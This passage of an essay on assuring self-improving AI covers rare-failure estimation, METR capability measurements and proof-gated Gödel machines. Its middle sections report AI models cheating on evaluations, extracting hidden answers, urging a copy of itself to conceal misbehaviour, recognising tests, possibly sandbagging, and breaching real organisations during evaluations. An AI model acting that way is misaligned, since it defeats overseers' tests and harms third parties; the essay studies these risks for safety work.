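For AI built by machine learning, Bloomfield and Rushby think the required understanding is infeasible, because the behaviour comes from millions or billions of trained weights that nobody can fully explain. They would trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can assure in the traditional way. For example, a learned controller may fly a drone while a conventional navigation system checks that the drone stays inside a permitted area and takes over if it doesn't. Nuclear plants have similar layers of protection. One system runs the plant, another brings it back towards safe operation, and a fully assured system shuts it down if the others fail.

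Such a guard depends on perceiving the situation correctly. In the 5.6 seconds before a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software classified the woman, who was walking her bicycle, variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown. It never correctly predicted her path, and a guard that relied on the same classifications would have failed too. Bloomfield and Rushby found no current way to assure that learned perception is reliable, and they warn against assuming that two differently designed systems fail independently.

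A conventional guard could usefully stop a seed AI from using more computers than it was allotted or from opening a network connection. But engineers can build such a guard only for conditions they can specify, and they cannot yet specify what counts as a corrupted goal.

### Reaching past the sample size

A count of failures leaves out most of what happens in a trial. Several research groups have tried to learn more from each run of a language model so that they can estimate the chance of events too rare to appear in an ordinary sample.

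One method, importance sampling, makes the rare event common in testing and then corrects the estimate to compensate. Suppose one input in a million triggers a failure. Testers draw inputs from a skewed distribution that makes each triggering input 100,000 times as likely, so about a tenth of their trials fail. They count each failure as 1/100,000 of a failure, and a few hundred trials give an estimate of about one in a million.

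Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, checked such estimates against measured probabilities. They fed random strings of tokens (words and word fragments) to three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and asked how often each model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of input, and they picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would rarely have produced the event even once.

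Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it works only if the testers' search reaches the inputs that matter. Otherwise the estimate is too low, often zero, and the testers cannot detect the error from the sample. Wu and Hilton gave the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse, so no search would find an input that produces a given code. Likewise, if a system misbehaved only when it saw one particular password, the search would miss that password.

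Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to whole answers to estimate how often a model would give a harmful reply to a fixed question. They adjust the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, to make harmful replies more frequent, and then reweight the results. They can also let the altered model write only the opening of a reply and have the original model finish it, which keeps the distribution of sampled replies closer to the original model's and makes the estimate less noisy. The method needs far fewer samples than asking the original model the same question repeatedly, but it again depends on the altered model producing the kinds of harmful reply that the original would produce.

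*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from near misses. It measures how likely each test query was to elicit a bad answer, even if the answer it actually got was harmless, and then how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of *e*⁻¹⁶, about one in nine million. A trial of those 100 queries would almost certainly produce no bad answers. But if the exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the worst of 1,000 queries has a probability of *e*⁻⁸, or 0.03%, the worst of 10,000 about 2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 14%.

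To make a forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the upper tails of many distributions take a similar form.

In one set of tests, they asked models for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. They also forecast how often a system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The typical error in those forecasts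 was also about a factor of ten.

These are good results for forecasts based on ten data points. But the forecasts extrapolated by a factor of a thousand at most, and they assumed that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Going from a thousand tests to 3 × 10¹¹ means extrapolating by a factor of 300 million, and the straight line would have to hold over that whole range.

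The remaining methods use the model's internals. Wu and Hilton recorded the activations just before the model's output and split each one into a part that favours the rare token and a remainder. They then combined every first part with every remainder, which turned 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is valid if the two parts are independent, but they only ensured that the parts were uncorrelated, and uncorrelated quantities can still take extreme values together. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. They remained interested in it because it can work where no search would find an input that produces the rare token.

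Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the recombination with sampling in stages. Their program draws artificial activations from a fitted distribution and scores each by how close it comes to producing the rare token. It discards those scoring below a threshold, copies the rest, varies the copies slightly and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth survive at each of nine stages, the estimate is 10⁻⁹, although each stage only has to measure a probability of one in ten.

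On the same small models, the staged method was more accurate than recombination in most comparisons that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. Recombination did better when underestimates were penalised more heavily, because it tends to overestimate, which is safer for catastrophic risks. The staged method depends on the fitted distribution, which treats the coordinates of an activation as independent and may have the wrong tails. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to this distribution. Some of the artificial activations may also not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence, not certification.

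Such estimates are hard to check. At a true probability of 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion reference runs contain only about four cases of the event, so the probability measured from them has a standard error of nearly 50%. At 10⁻¹¹, most sets of 4.3 billion runs would contain no cases.

Wu and Hilton suggested a use that is relevant to systems that behave well only when they believe they are being tested. Testers could construct a range of inputs wide enough to give every situation the system might later meet some small probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action over the whole range. A situation that would have been unfamiliar would then be a rare case within that range. However, the probabilities might be far below 10⁻⁹, and the action would be a long plan carried out in the world rather than a single token. Extrapolation and staged climbing also need near misses, and there may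 be none to find if a faulty rewrite behaves perfectly until one exact condition holds.

### Where a bound of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ comes from

Steinhardt, commenting on the 2013 post, proposed a statistical bound of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky asked him how anyone could get such a figure for a general problem without trying 10¹⁰⁰ examples. He added that even with that many, the guarantee would be only as strong as one's belief that the samples came from exactly the distribution the system will meet, down to the hundredth decimal place.

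Steinhardt answered that it depends on the sort of guarantee. With independent samples, one can show that two averages differ by at most 0.01, with only a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being wrong, using far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ samples. He was right. About 23,000 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at that confidence, because a system that fails 1% of the time has less than a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of passing them all. But the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is the chance of a misleading test result, and the failure rate could still be just under 1%. Showing from trials alone that the failure rate itself is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would take about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ trials without a failure.

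Some procedures do reduce the probability of the error that matters to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a large number *N* is prime by doing a short calculation with a random number from 1 to *N* − 1, called a base. Every base passes if *N* is prime, but at most a quarter pass if *N* is an odd composite number. For *N* = 9, for instance, only 1 and 8 pass of the eight possible bases. The probability that 167 independently chosen bases all pass for an odd composite number is therefore at most 4⁻¹⁶⁷, which is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

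The 167 trials are so powerful because mathematicians have proved that every composite number, even one chosen to fool the test, fails for at least three quarters of the bases. The tester also draws the bases herself, so she does not have to guess their distribution. Neither holds for a seed AI. No theorem guarantees that a rewrite which corrupts the system's goals will misbehave in any fixed share of tests. A rewrite that goes wrong in one situation out of a million would pass 167 random tests with a probability of 99.98%.

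Such methods can sometimes work on an opaque system. Suppose an unknown program is given two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, and returns a table *C* as their product. The tester can pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less work than multiplying the tables. A wrong answer passes each round at most half the time, so 333 independent rounds reduce the chance of accepting one to below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The test relies on the structure of the task, so the tester doesn't need to know how the program works. But she does need an exact statement of what a correct answer is, and no such statement is available for a seed AI's goals.

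Steinhardt wrote in the exchange that if a problem has no structure at all, statistics can't do better than the number of samples allows, but nobody can prove anything about it either. It seemed unimaginative to him to expect enough structure for strong proofs about self-modification but none that statistics could exploit. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats proof and statistics as opposed. Yudkowsky, however, had in mind bounds that use both, combining a proof with the measured failure rates of transistors.

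Another commenter said that even a theorem prover running on today's hardware goes wrong with a probability far above 10⁻¹⁰⁰. No physical gate will meet that figure, whatever method it uses, but the accumulation formula requires only about 10⁻¹¹.

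## How well the capabilities of a first seed AI can be measured

Tests can't rule out very rare failures, but they can measure what a system can do, and developers match their precautions to that estimate. An ordinary firewall may be enough for a system that can find only simple bugs, but it offers little protection against one that can break into well-defended networks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development.

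The upper end of a capability estimate matters more for safety than its middle. Overestimating a system wastes time and money on unnecessary protection, but a developer that underestimates it will have weak precautions and no reason to suspect them. If the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, precautions just strong enough for the estimated capability will be too weak about half the time.

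### Ability in hours of human work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can do, counted in the time a skilled person needs for them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The paper came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR times professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each model six times on each task, and fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the horizon, the estimated chance of success on a task of length *t* is

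1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing about four hours for 80% success. The formula gives both numbers if *b* is 1. With that value, it also gives the model a 99% chance of success on tasks of about ten minutes and a 10% chance on tasks of 144 hours, more than three working weeks.

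The ten-minute figure matters to someone who wants to rely on the model, while the 144-hour figure matters to someone who has to guard against it, since an attack that works one time in ten is still a serious danger. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* adds that for some achievements, such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate at all would be transformative. Both figures are extrapolated from a fitted curve. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because that would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

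### Too few hard tasks

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Once a model can do most of the shorter tasks, the estimate of its capabilities depends heavily on those five, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

The interval of 8.5 to 55 hours shows roughly how much the estimate might have changed if METR had drawn other tasks of the same kind. It does not account for errors in the human completion times. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded as exact, although some tasks had few attempts and some had no successful ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which widened the intervals by 14%. Counting failed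 human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individual people differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. For Mythos Preview, that alone could put the horizon anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

The same proportional increase in task length does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily with task length on either side of that range. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

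Before METR had a figure for Mythos Preview, forecasters made their own estimates of its time horizon. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) fitted a line to earlier models' general scores and horizons and predicted 16 hours. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours. METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" supports Donahue's prediction, but only weakly, because it sets no upper limit. A developer choosing precautions in early April would have had two estimates that differed by more than a factor of five.

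METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Measurement is still difficult, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) indicate in the title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Longer tests take longer to write, and timing people on them takes longer too. For a first seed AI, the hardest tasks would be ones that nobody has done.

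### Drawing out everything a system can do

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages what it remembers. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with a standard harness and 99.9% with a specialised one. Anyone who had seen only the lower score would have badly underestimated what the model could do. Since a seed AI could write its own harness, testers would have to test it with a harness at least as good as the one it will later build.

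Safety filters can hide ability too. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested agents on long assignments in 11 fields, and Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with only 12%. SemiAnalysis thought filters had held back both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and when the firm left out the three affected fields, Astra moved from third place to first. Such a low score fairly describes the product with its filter in place, but someone who stole the model, or a system able to rewrite its own software, might remove the filter.

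Cheating makes the estimate uncertain in another way. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade, and in one case extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

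| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do those tasks honestly, but it may have taken a shortcut through a task it could have done. Leaving the runs out assumes that they hold no information, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Each interval describes the uncertainty under one of these assumptions but not the uncertainty about which assumption is right, so the full range is wider than any of them. METR considered none of the three values robust.

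METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities, so the evaluation designed to answer the question did not settle it. Skilled cheating is also an ability that matters for safety. If a model can find the hidden parts of a test environment, that is evidence about whether it could get around other controls, even if it scores zero on the task.

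### Systems that recognise a test

Some errors arise from how the system responds to being tested. Suppose a system does something dangerous in one in a thousand ordinary situations, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Testers would then see the behaviour once in 100,000 trials on average. The system would have a 97% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure, and testers applying the rule of three would then wrongly put its failure rate below one in a thousand.

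Measurements of ability can also be too low if a system deliberately performs badly, for example because it expects a high score to bring restrictions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for this on OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI reviewer read the reasoning GPT-5 wrote out while it worked, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading.

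With GPT-5.6 Sol a year later, METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment". It gave no figures for how often this happened or how much it changed the results. OpenAI reported incidents to METR that included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, because worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. It would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since training might have taught that model to avoid detection.

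That argument is sensible for a model whose reasoning people can read, but if visible misbehaviour disappears, that might be a worse sign than the misbehaviour itself, because the model may have learned to hide it. METR thinks that ordinary tests before release can't tell an honest model from one that hides better, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. It also praised OpenAI for not training on the model's written reasoning. Such training would push the model to conceal its intentions, and a seed AI in charge of its own training could cause this by accident if it rewarded shorter or neater reasoning.

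### Results that go out of date

Even a correct measurement describes only the version tested. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks later, on 17 November. The new version scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The lower cost also matters because the same budget now buys more than three attempts instead of one.

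METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and its public chart leaves out some notable models. Developers also have stronger models than the public has seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. An evaluator can just about keep up with that pace. If a seed AI replaced itself every few days, each result would apply to a version that had already been replaced.

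### When the test does the damage

A test of dangerous abilities can also cause the harm it is meant to warn of. According to OpenAI's incident report, OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, on 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

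At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches dated back to April.

People found out about these failures and could still respond, so they were not catastrophic in the sense used in the argument for guarantees. But OpenAI took a week to trace an attack to its own test, and months passed between Anthropic's earliest breach and its disclosure. To find out everything a system can do, testers give it good tools, plenty of computing power and a strong incentive to succeed, all of which make a leak worse. If they hold back, they may underestimate its abilities. Stronger isolation reduces this conflict, but testers need some idea of the system's abilities to choose the isolation, and the test was supposed to provide that.

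A developer can partly avoid this circular problem by starting with weak versions and tightening the isolation as abilities grow. That works if each version is only a little stronger than the last, but a seed AI might improve in larger steps. Testers should also plan for rule-breaking, which is already common. In SemiAnalysis's tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

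### How close current systems come to a seed AI

AI systems already help make their successors, so they meet part of the definition of a seed AI. It is harder to say how much they contribute. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind those figures.

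OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for its agents on real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rates rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing code for running finished models. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

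The closest outside look at a developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, compared with about twice its old pace with AI.

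The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for uncertainty about METR's choice of method. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Readers can't check most of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

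The threshold of two years of progress in one falls in the middle of this uncertainty, so a measured speedup that could be 1.3 or 3 cannot show whether a safety rule that takes effect at 2 applies. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, and that one indicator there implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

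Naam thinks the common charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. From the companies' own data, he calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools) and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but training compute is only one of those inputs.

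His comparison is a strong reason not to read a benchmark horizon as a description of ordinary work, but it is weaker evidence that progress is slow. Researchers may give agents harder or vaguer assignments as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down while ability rises. OpenAI's success rates for tasks of the same estimated length still at least doubled in seven months.

METR's newer tests of judgement support the sceptics more directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what to measure is a large part of research, and a seed AI would need that skill to judge its own changes. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish,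 a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. It also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, though it changed its mind about this several times as it learned more. People still direct the research that current systems speed up, whereas a seed AI would direct much of it itself.

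### What measurement would need

Measurement still has some use, because horizons have grown regularly enough for evaluators to reason from the trend. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with earlier models, and judged the model a low-risk step. ErnestScribbler's recalculation supports reasoning from the trend, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, even where the horizons changed a great deal.

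But a steady trend can steepen. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes time horizons growing about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year more recently. A forecast based on the old rate would have been too low by a factor of more than three after one year. METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also depended on no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in the world. A seed AI might change all three. Its developers would need to know which redesigns leave the trend intact to extrapolate safely.

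A safety margin can cover errors of this size for a seed AI only if its developers can limit how much it improves before the next measurement. If a developer prepares for a system with four times the measured horizon, and horizons double every four months, the margin lasts eight months. If the measurement was too low by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the margin lasts a little over three months, and if AI then doubles the pace of progress, about seven weeks.

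Developers could test the system repeatedly during training and pause until each result is in. Unless the tests were faster than METR's current ones, each pause would last weeks. Someone would also need the power to enforce the pauses, and each additional round of testing would give the system another chance to learn to recognize tests.

Outside evaluators can catch errors that a developer has reasons to overlook, as METR's review of Anthropic's claim shows, but their position is still weak. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and five tasks, did not check whether Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds, and let Anthropic review and edit the summary. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information, and METR warned the public not to treat that evaluation as formal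 oversight. Six METR staff are now due to get access to Anthropic similar to that of employees, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that such access remains at the company's discretion. Evaluators of a seed AI would need to see each new version before it started work on the next, and would need the authority to stop it.

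## Self-modification allowed only by proof

Evaluators who test each version of a seed AI would fall behind if it replaced itself every few days. Requiring a proof for each change would remove the need for trial runs, because a proof can be about code that has never run. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes the best-known design of this kind. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed self-referential formal statements in 1931.

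### How a Gödel machine decides

The machine runs only once, for *T* time steps, and starts with two programs. A problem solver deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot with an ordinary learning algorithm. Meanwhile, a proof searcher looks for better software, starting from axioms the designers wrote into it.

Some axioms describe the hardware. One might state that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere. Others give the initial contents of the memory, including the machine's own software. A program can contain a complete description of itself, as programs that print their own source code do, so this isn't circular. Environment axioms describe limits on how the world can respond to what the machine does. The rest cover arithmetic, probability, and the rewards and penalties for events, such as a robot hitting an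 obstacle.

The axioms also define a utility function, which gives the machine its goal. Schmidhuber's standard example is the expected total reward from the present step to the end of the machine's life:

*u* = E[*r*(now) + *r*(now + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at step *t*, and E is the average over everything the axioms leave uncertain, so the model of the environment may be probabilistic. Designers don't need to know the right probability distribution, as long as they can name a set of distributions that contains it. A theorem might then state that a certain signal will arrive within 15,597 steps with a probability above 99.8%, whichever distribution in the set is correct. Schmidhuber suggested modeling the hardware probabilistically too, because real chips make errors.

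The proof searcher tries out small programs called proof techniques, which build proofs one line at a time. A technique can add a line only by fetching an axiom, by applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or by recording what some part of the memory contains at that moment. An invalid line can't get in. The technique can also write a candidate rewrite into a part of the memory called *switchprog*. It then tries to prove a "target theorem", which has this form for some time *t*₁ in the near future:

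*u*(switch to the new program at *t*₁) > *u*(keep the current program at *t*₁)

When a proof ends in such a theorem, a short routine checks whether *t*₁ has passed. If not, the routine changes a "switch bit" from 0 to 1, waits until *t*₁ and hands control to *switchprog*, which may overwrite everything except a few parts of the memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

The machine only has to prove which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either one. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that leaving now is better than going hungry. So it rewrites only that part of its plan and leaves the rest for later.

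### What the proof covers

A proof that justifies one rewrite also covers every later rewrite that results from it. When a reader asked Schmidhuber what would prevent later rewrites from being destructive, he answered that both sides of the inequality in the target theorem extend to the end of the machine's life. The new program's expected utility therefore already includes the rewards that follow from any further rewrites it makes. If the program were likely to ruin itself later, its expected utility would be low and the theorem would be false.

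The value of keeping the current program also includes all the rewrites its searcher might find later, because the searcher would keep running. Schmidhuber concludes that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that passes the proof test is better than waiting for another.

Requiring a proof does not necessarily remove risks that recur with every change, because the machine proves that a rewrite has higher expected utility, not that it is safe. Suppose each rewrite would double the machine's future reward but has a 1% chance of destroying the machine, after which it receives no reward. Each rewrite then multiplies the expected reward by 1.98, so the machine can correctly prove that it should go ahead, even though the risk remains 1% each time. After a hundred such rewrites, its expected reward is about 5 × 10²⁹ times what it was at the start, and its chance of having survived is 37%.

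A fixed penalty for catastrophe helps only while the reward is small. If the original reward counts as 1 and destruction as −1,000, the first rewrite has an expected utility of about −8 and the machine rejects it. But if the reward has already grown to 1,024 by other means, a rewrite that doubles it has an expected utility of about 2,018, so the machine accepts the same 1% risk. Designers could prevent this by capping the reward and making the penalty large in comparison. Schmidhuber notes that they could also choose a utility function that considers the worst case instead of the average. The machine would then never accept an avoidable chance of ruin, but it might also be able to prove that very few actions are worth taking.

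The design protects the goal itself more strongly. A Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is better by the current one's standard, so it can't adopt a bogus function that gives huge rewards for nothing. The proof searcher has no such protection. In an environment where the best policy is to press one lever forever, the machine may delete its searcher to press the lever faster.

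### The objection from Rice's theorem

Critics of proof-based gates often cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. Being a real improvement on the current software is a property of this kind, so no gate can sort all possible rewrites correctly.

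Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, turn this into a concrete example. They give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 when its input is 0, and a score of 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. The current program scores 0. The gate always reaches a decision, and someone submits a candidate that works as follows:

1. It runs a copy of the gate on itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that one can write a program that refers to its own code in this way.
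2. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

The candidate is no improvement if the gate accepts it and a real improvement if the gate rejects it, so the gate errs either way. Random decisions don't help, because if a gate erred on each candidate with a probability of at most one third, one could build a gate that never erred by following every possible sequence of the first gate's coin flips and calculating how likely it was to accept. Moser and colleagues also consider a search program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if the list contains any. It fails too, because the list can contain a candidate whose behaviour depends on what the search program chooses.

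These results rule out a gate that accepts every improvement and nothing else. Safety requires only that the gate reject everything that isn't an improvement, and a gate that rejects all rewrites does this. A more useful gate accepts the rewrites it can prove to be good and rejects the rest, including the candidate above. A designer doesn't have to judge every possible program and can stick to programs that are easy to analyse, as bridge engineers do with their designs. Schmidhuber similarly replied that his machine ignores any improvement whose value it can't prove, and that it deals with a limited number of events in a finite life, whereas Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs.

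This answers the objection that Rice's theorem makes proof-based gates impossible. It doesn't show that such gates would be useful, because nobody knows how many valuable rewrites can't be proved acceptable. For systems built from trained neural networks, that might be nearly all of them.

Moser and colleagues show that a gate can find every improvement without mistakes if it runs each candidate for a fixed time and considers a fixed number of proposals, because it can try them all. But such a gate judges candidates by their scores within the time limit, and Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which that score rises at every step while the true score falls.

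Their self-referring candidate also points to a harder problem, which is that a reliable gate can't use its own reliability as a premise in the way its designers can. People who trust the gate never to accept a bad rewrite can work out that the candidate is an improvement. Accepting it would be a mistake, so the gate will reject it, and the candidate will then output 1. If the gate could prove its own reliability and had time to derive this argument, it would prove the candidate good and wrongly accept it.

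### Why nobody has built a full Gödel machine

In the 2006 edition of his paper, Schmidhuber still listed as open the practical question of which useful theorems designers should supply at the start so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

The question matters because the searcher gives each proof technique a share of its time that shrinks as the technique gets longer. If there are ten possible instructions, a technique three instructions long gets about a thousandth of the time, and one twenty instructions long gets about 10⁻²⁰. Suppose the twenty-instruction technique needs a thousand steps to write out its proof. The searcher might then take around 10²³ steps to produce it, or about three million years at a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber proves that no method can beat this search by more than a constant factor as problems get harder, but in this example the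 constant is about 10²⁰. The machine may later rewrite its searcher to be much faster, but it has to use the original slow searcher to find that rewrite.

A trained model that suggests promising proofs could avoid most of this search, as the long machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem indicates. The other obstacle is that someone has to write the axioms. Proving that a change to a billion parameters will raise a language model's expected reward would require a formal description of the model's surroundings that is accurate enough to support the conclusion and simple enough to reason with, and nobody has one. More recent programs with similar names, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Statistical Gödel Machine, use tests instead of proofs.

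Another difficulty would remain even with perfect axioms and unlimited time. Suppose a proposed rewrite would give the machine a faster proof searcher. Finding proofs sooner helps only if the rewrites that the new searcher proves useful really are useful. So the machine must first establish that it can rely on proofs it has not yet seen.

### A parent that has to trust its successor's proofs

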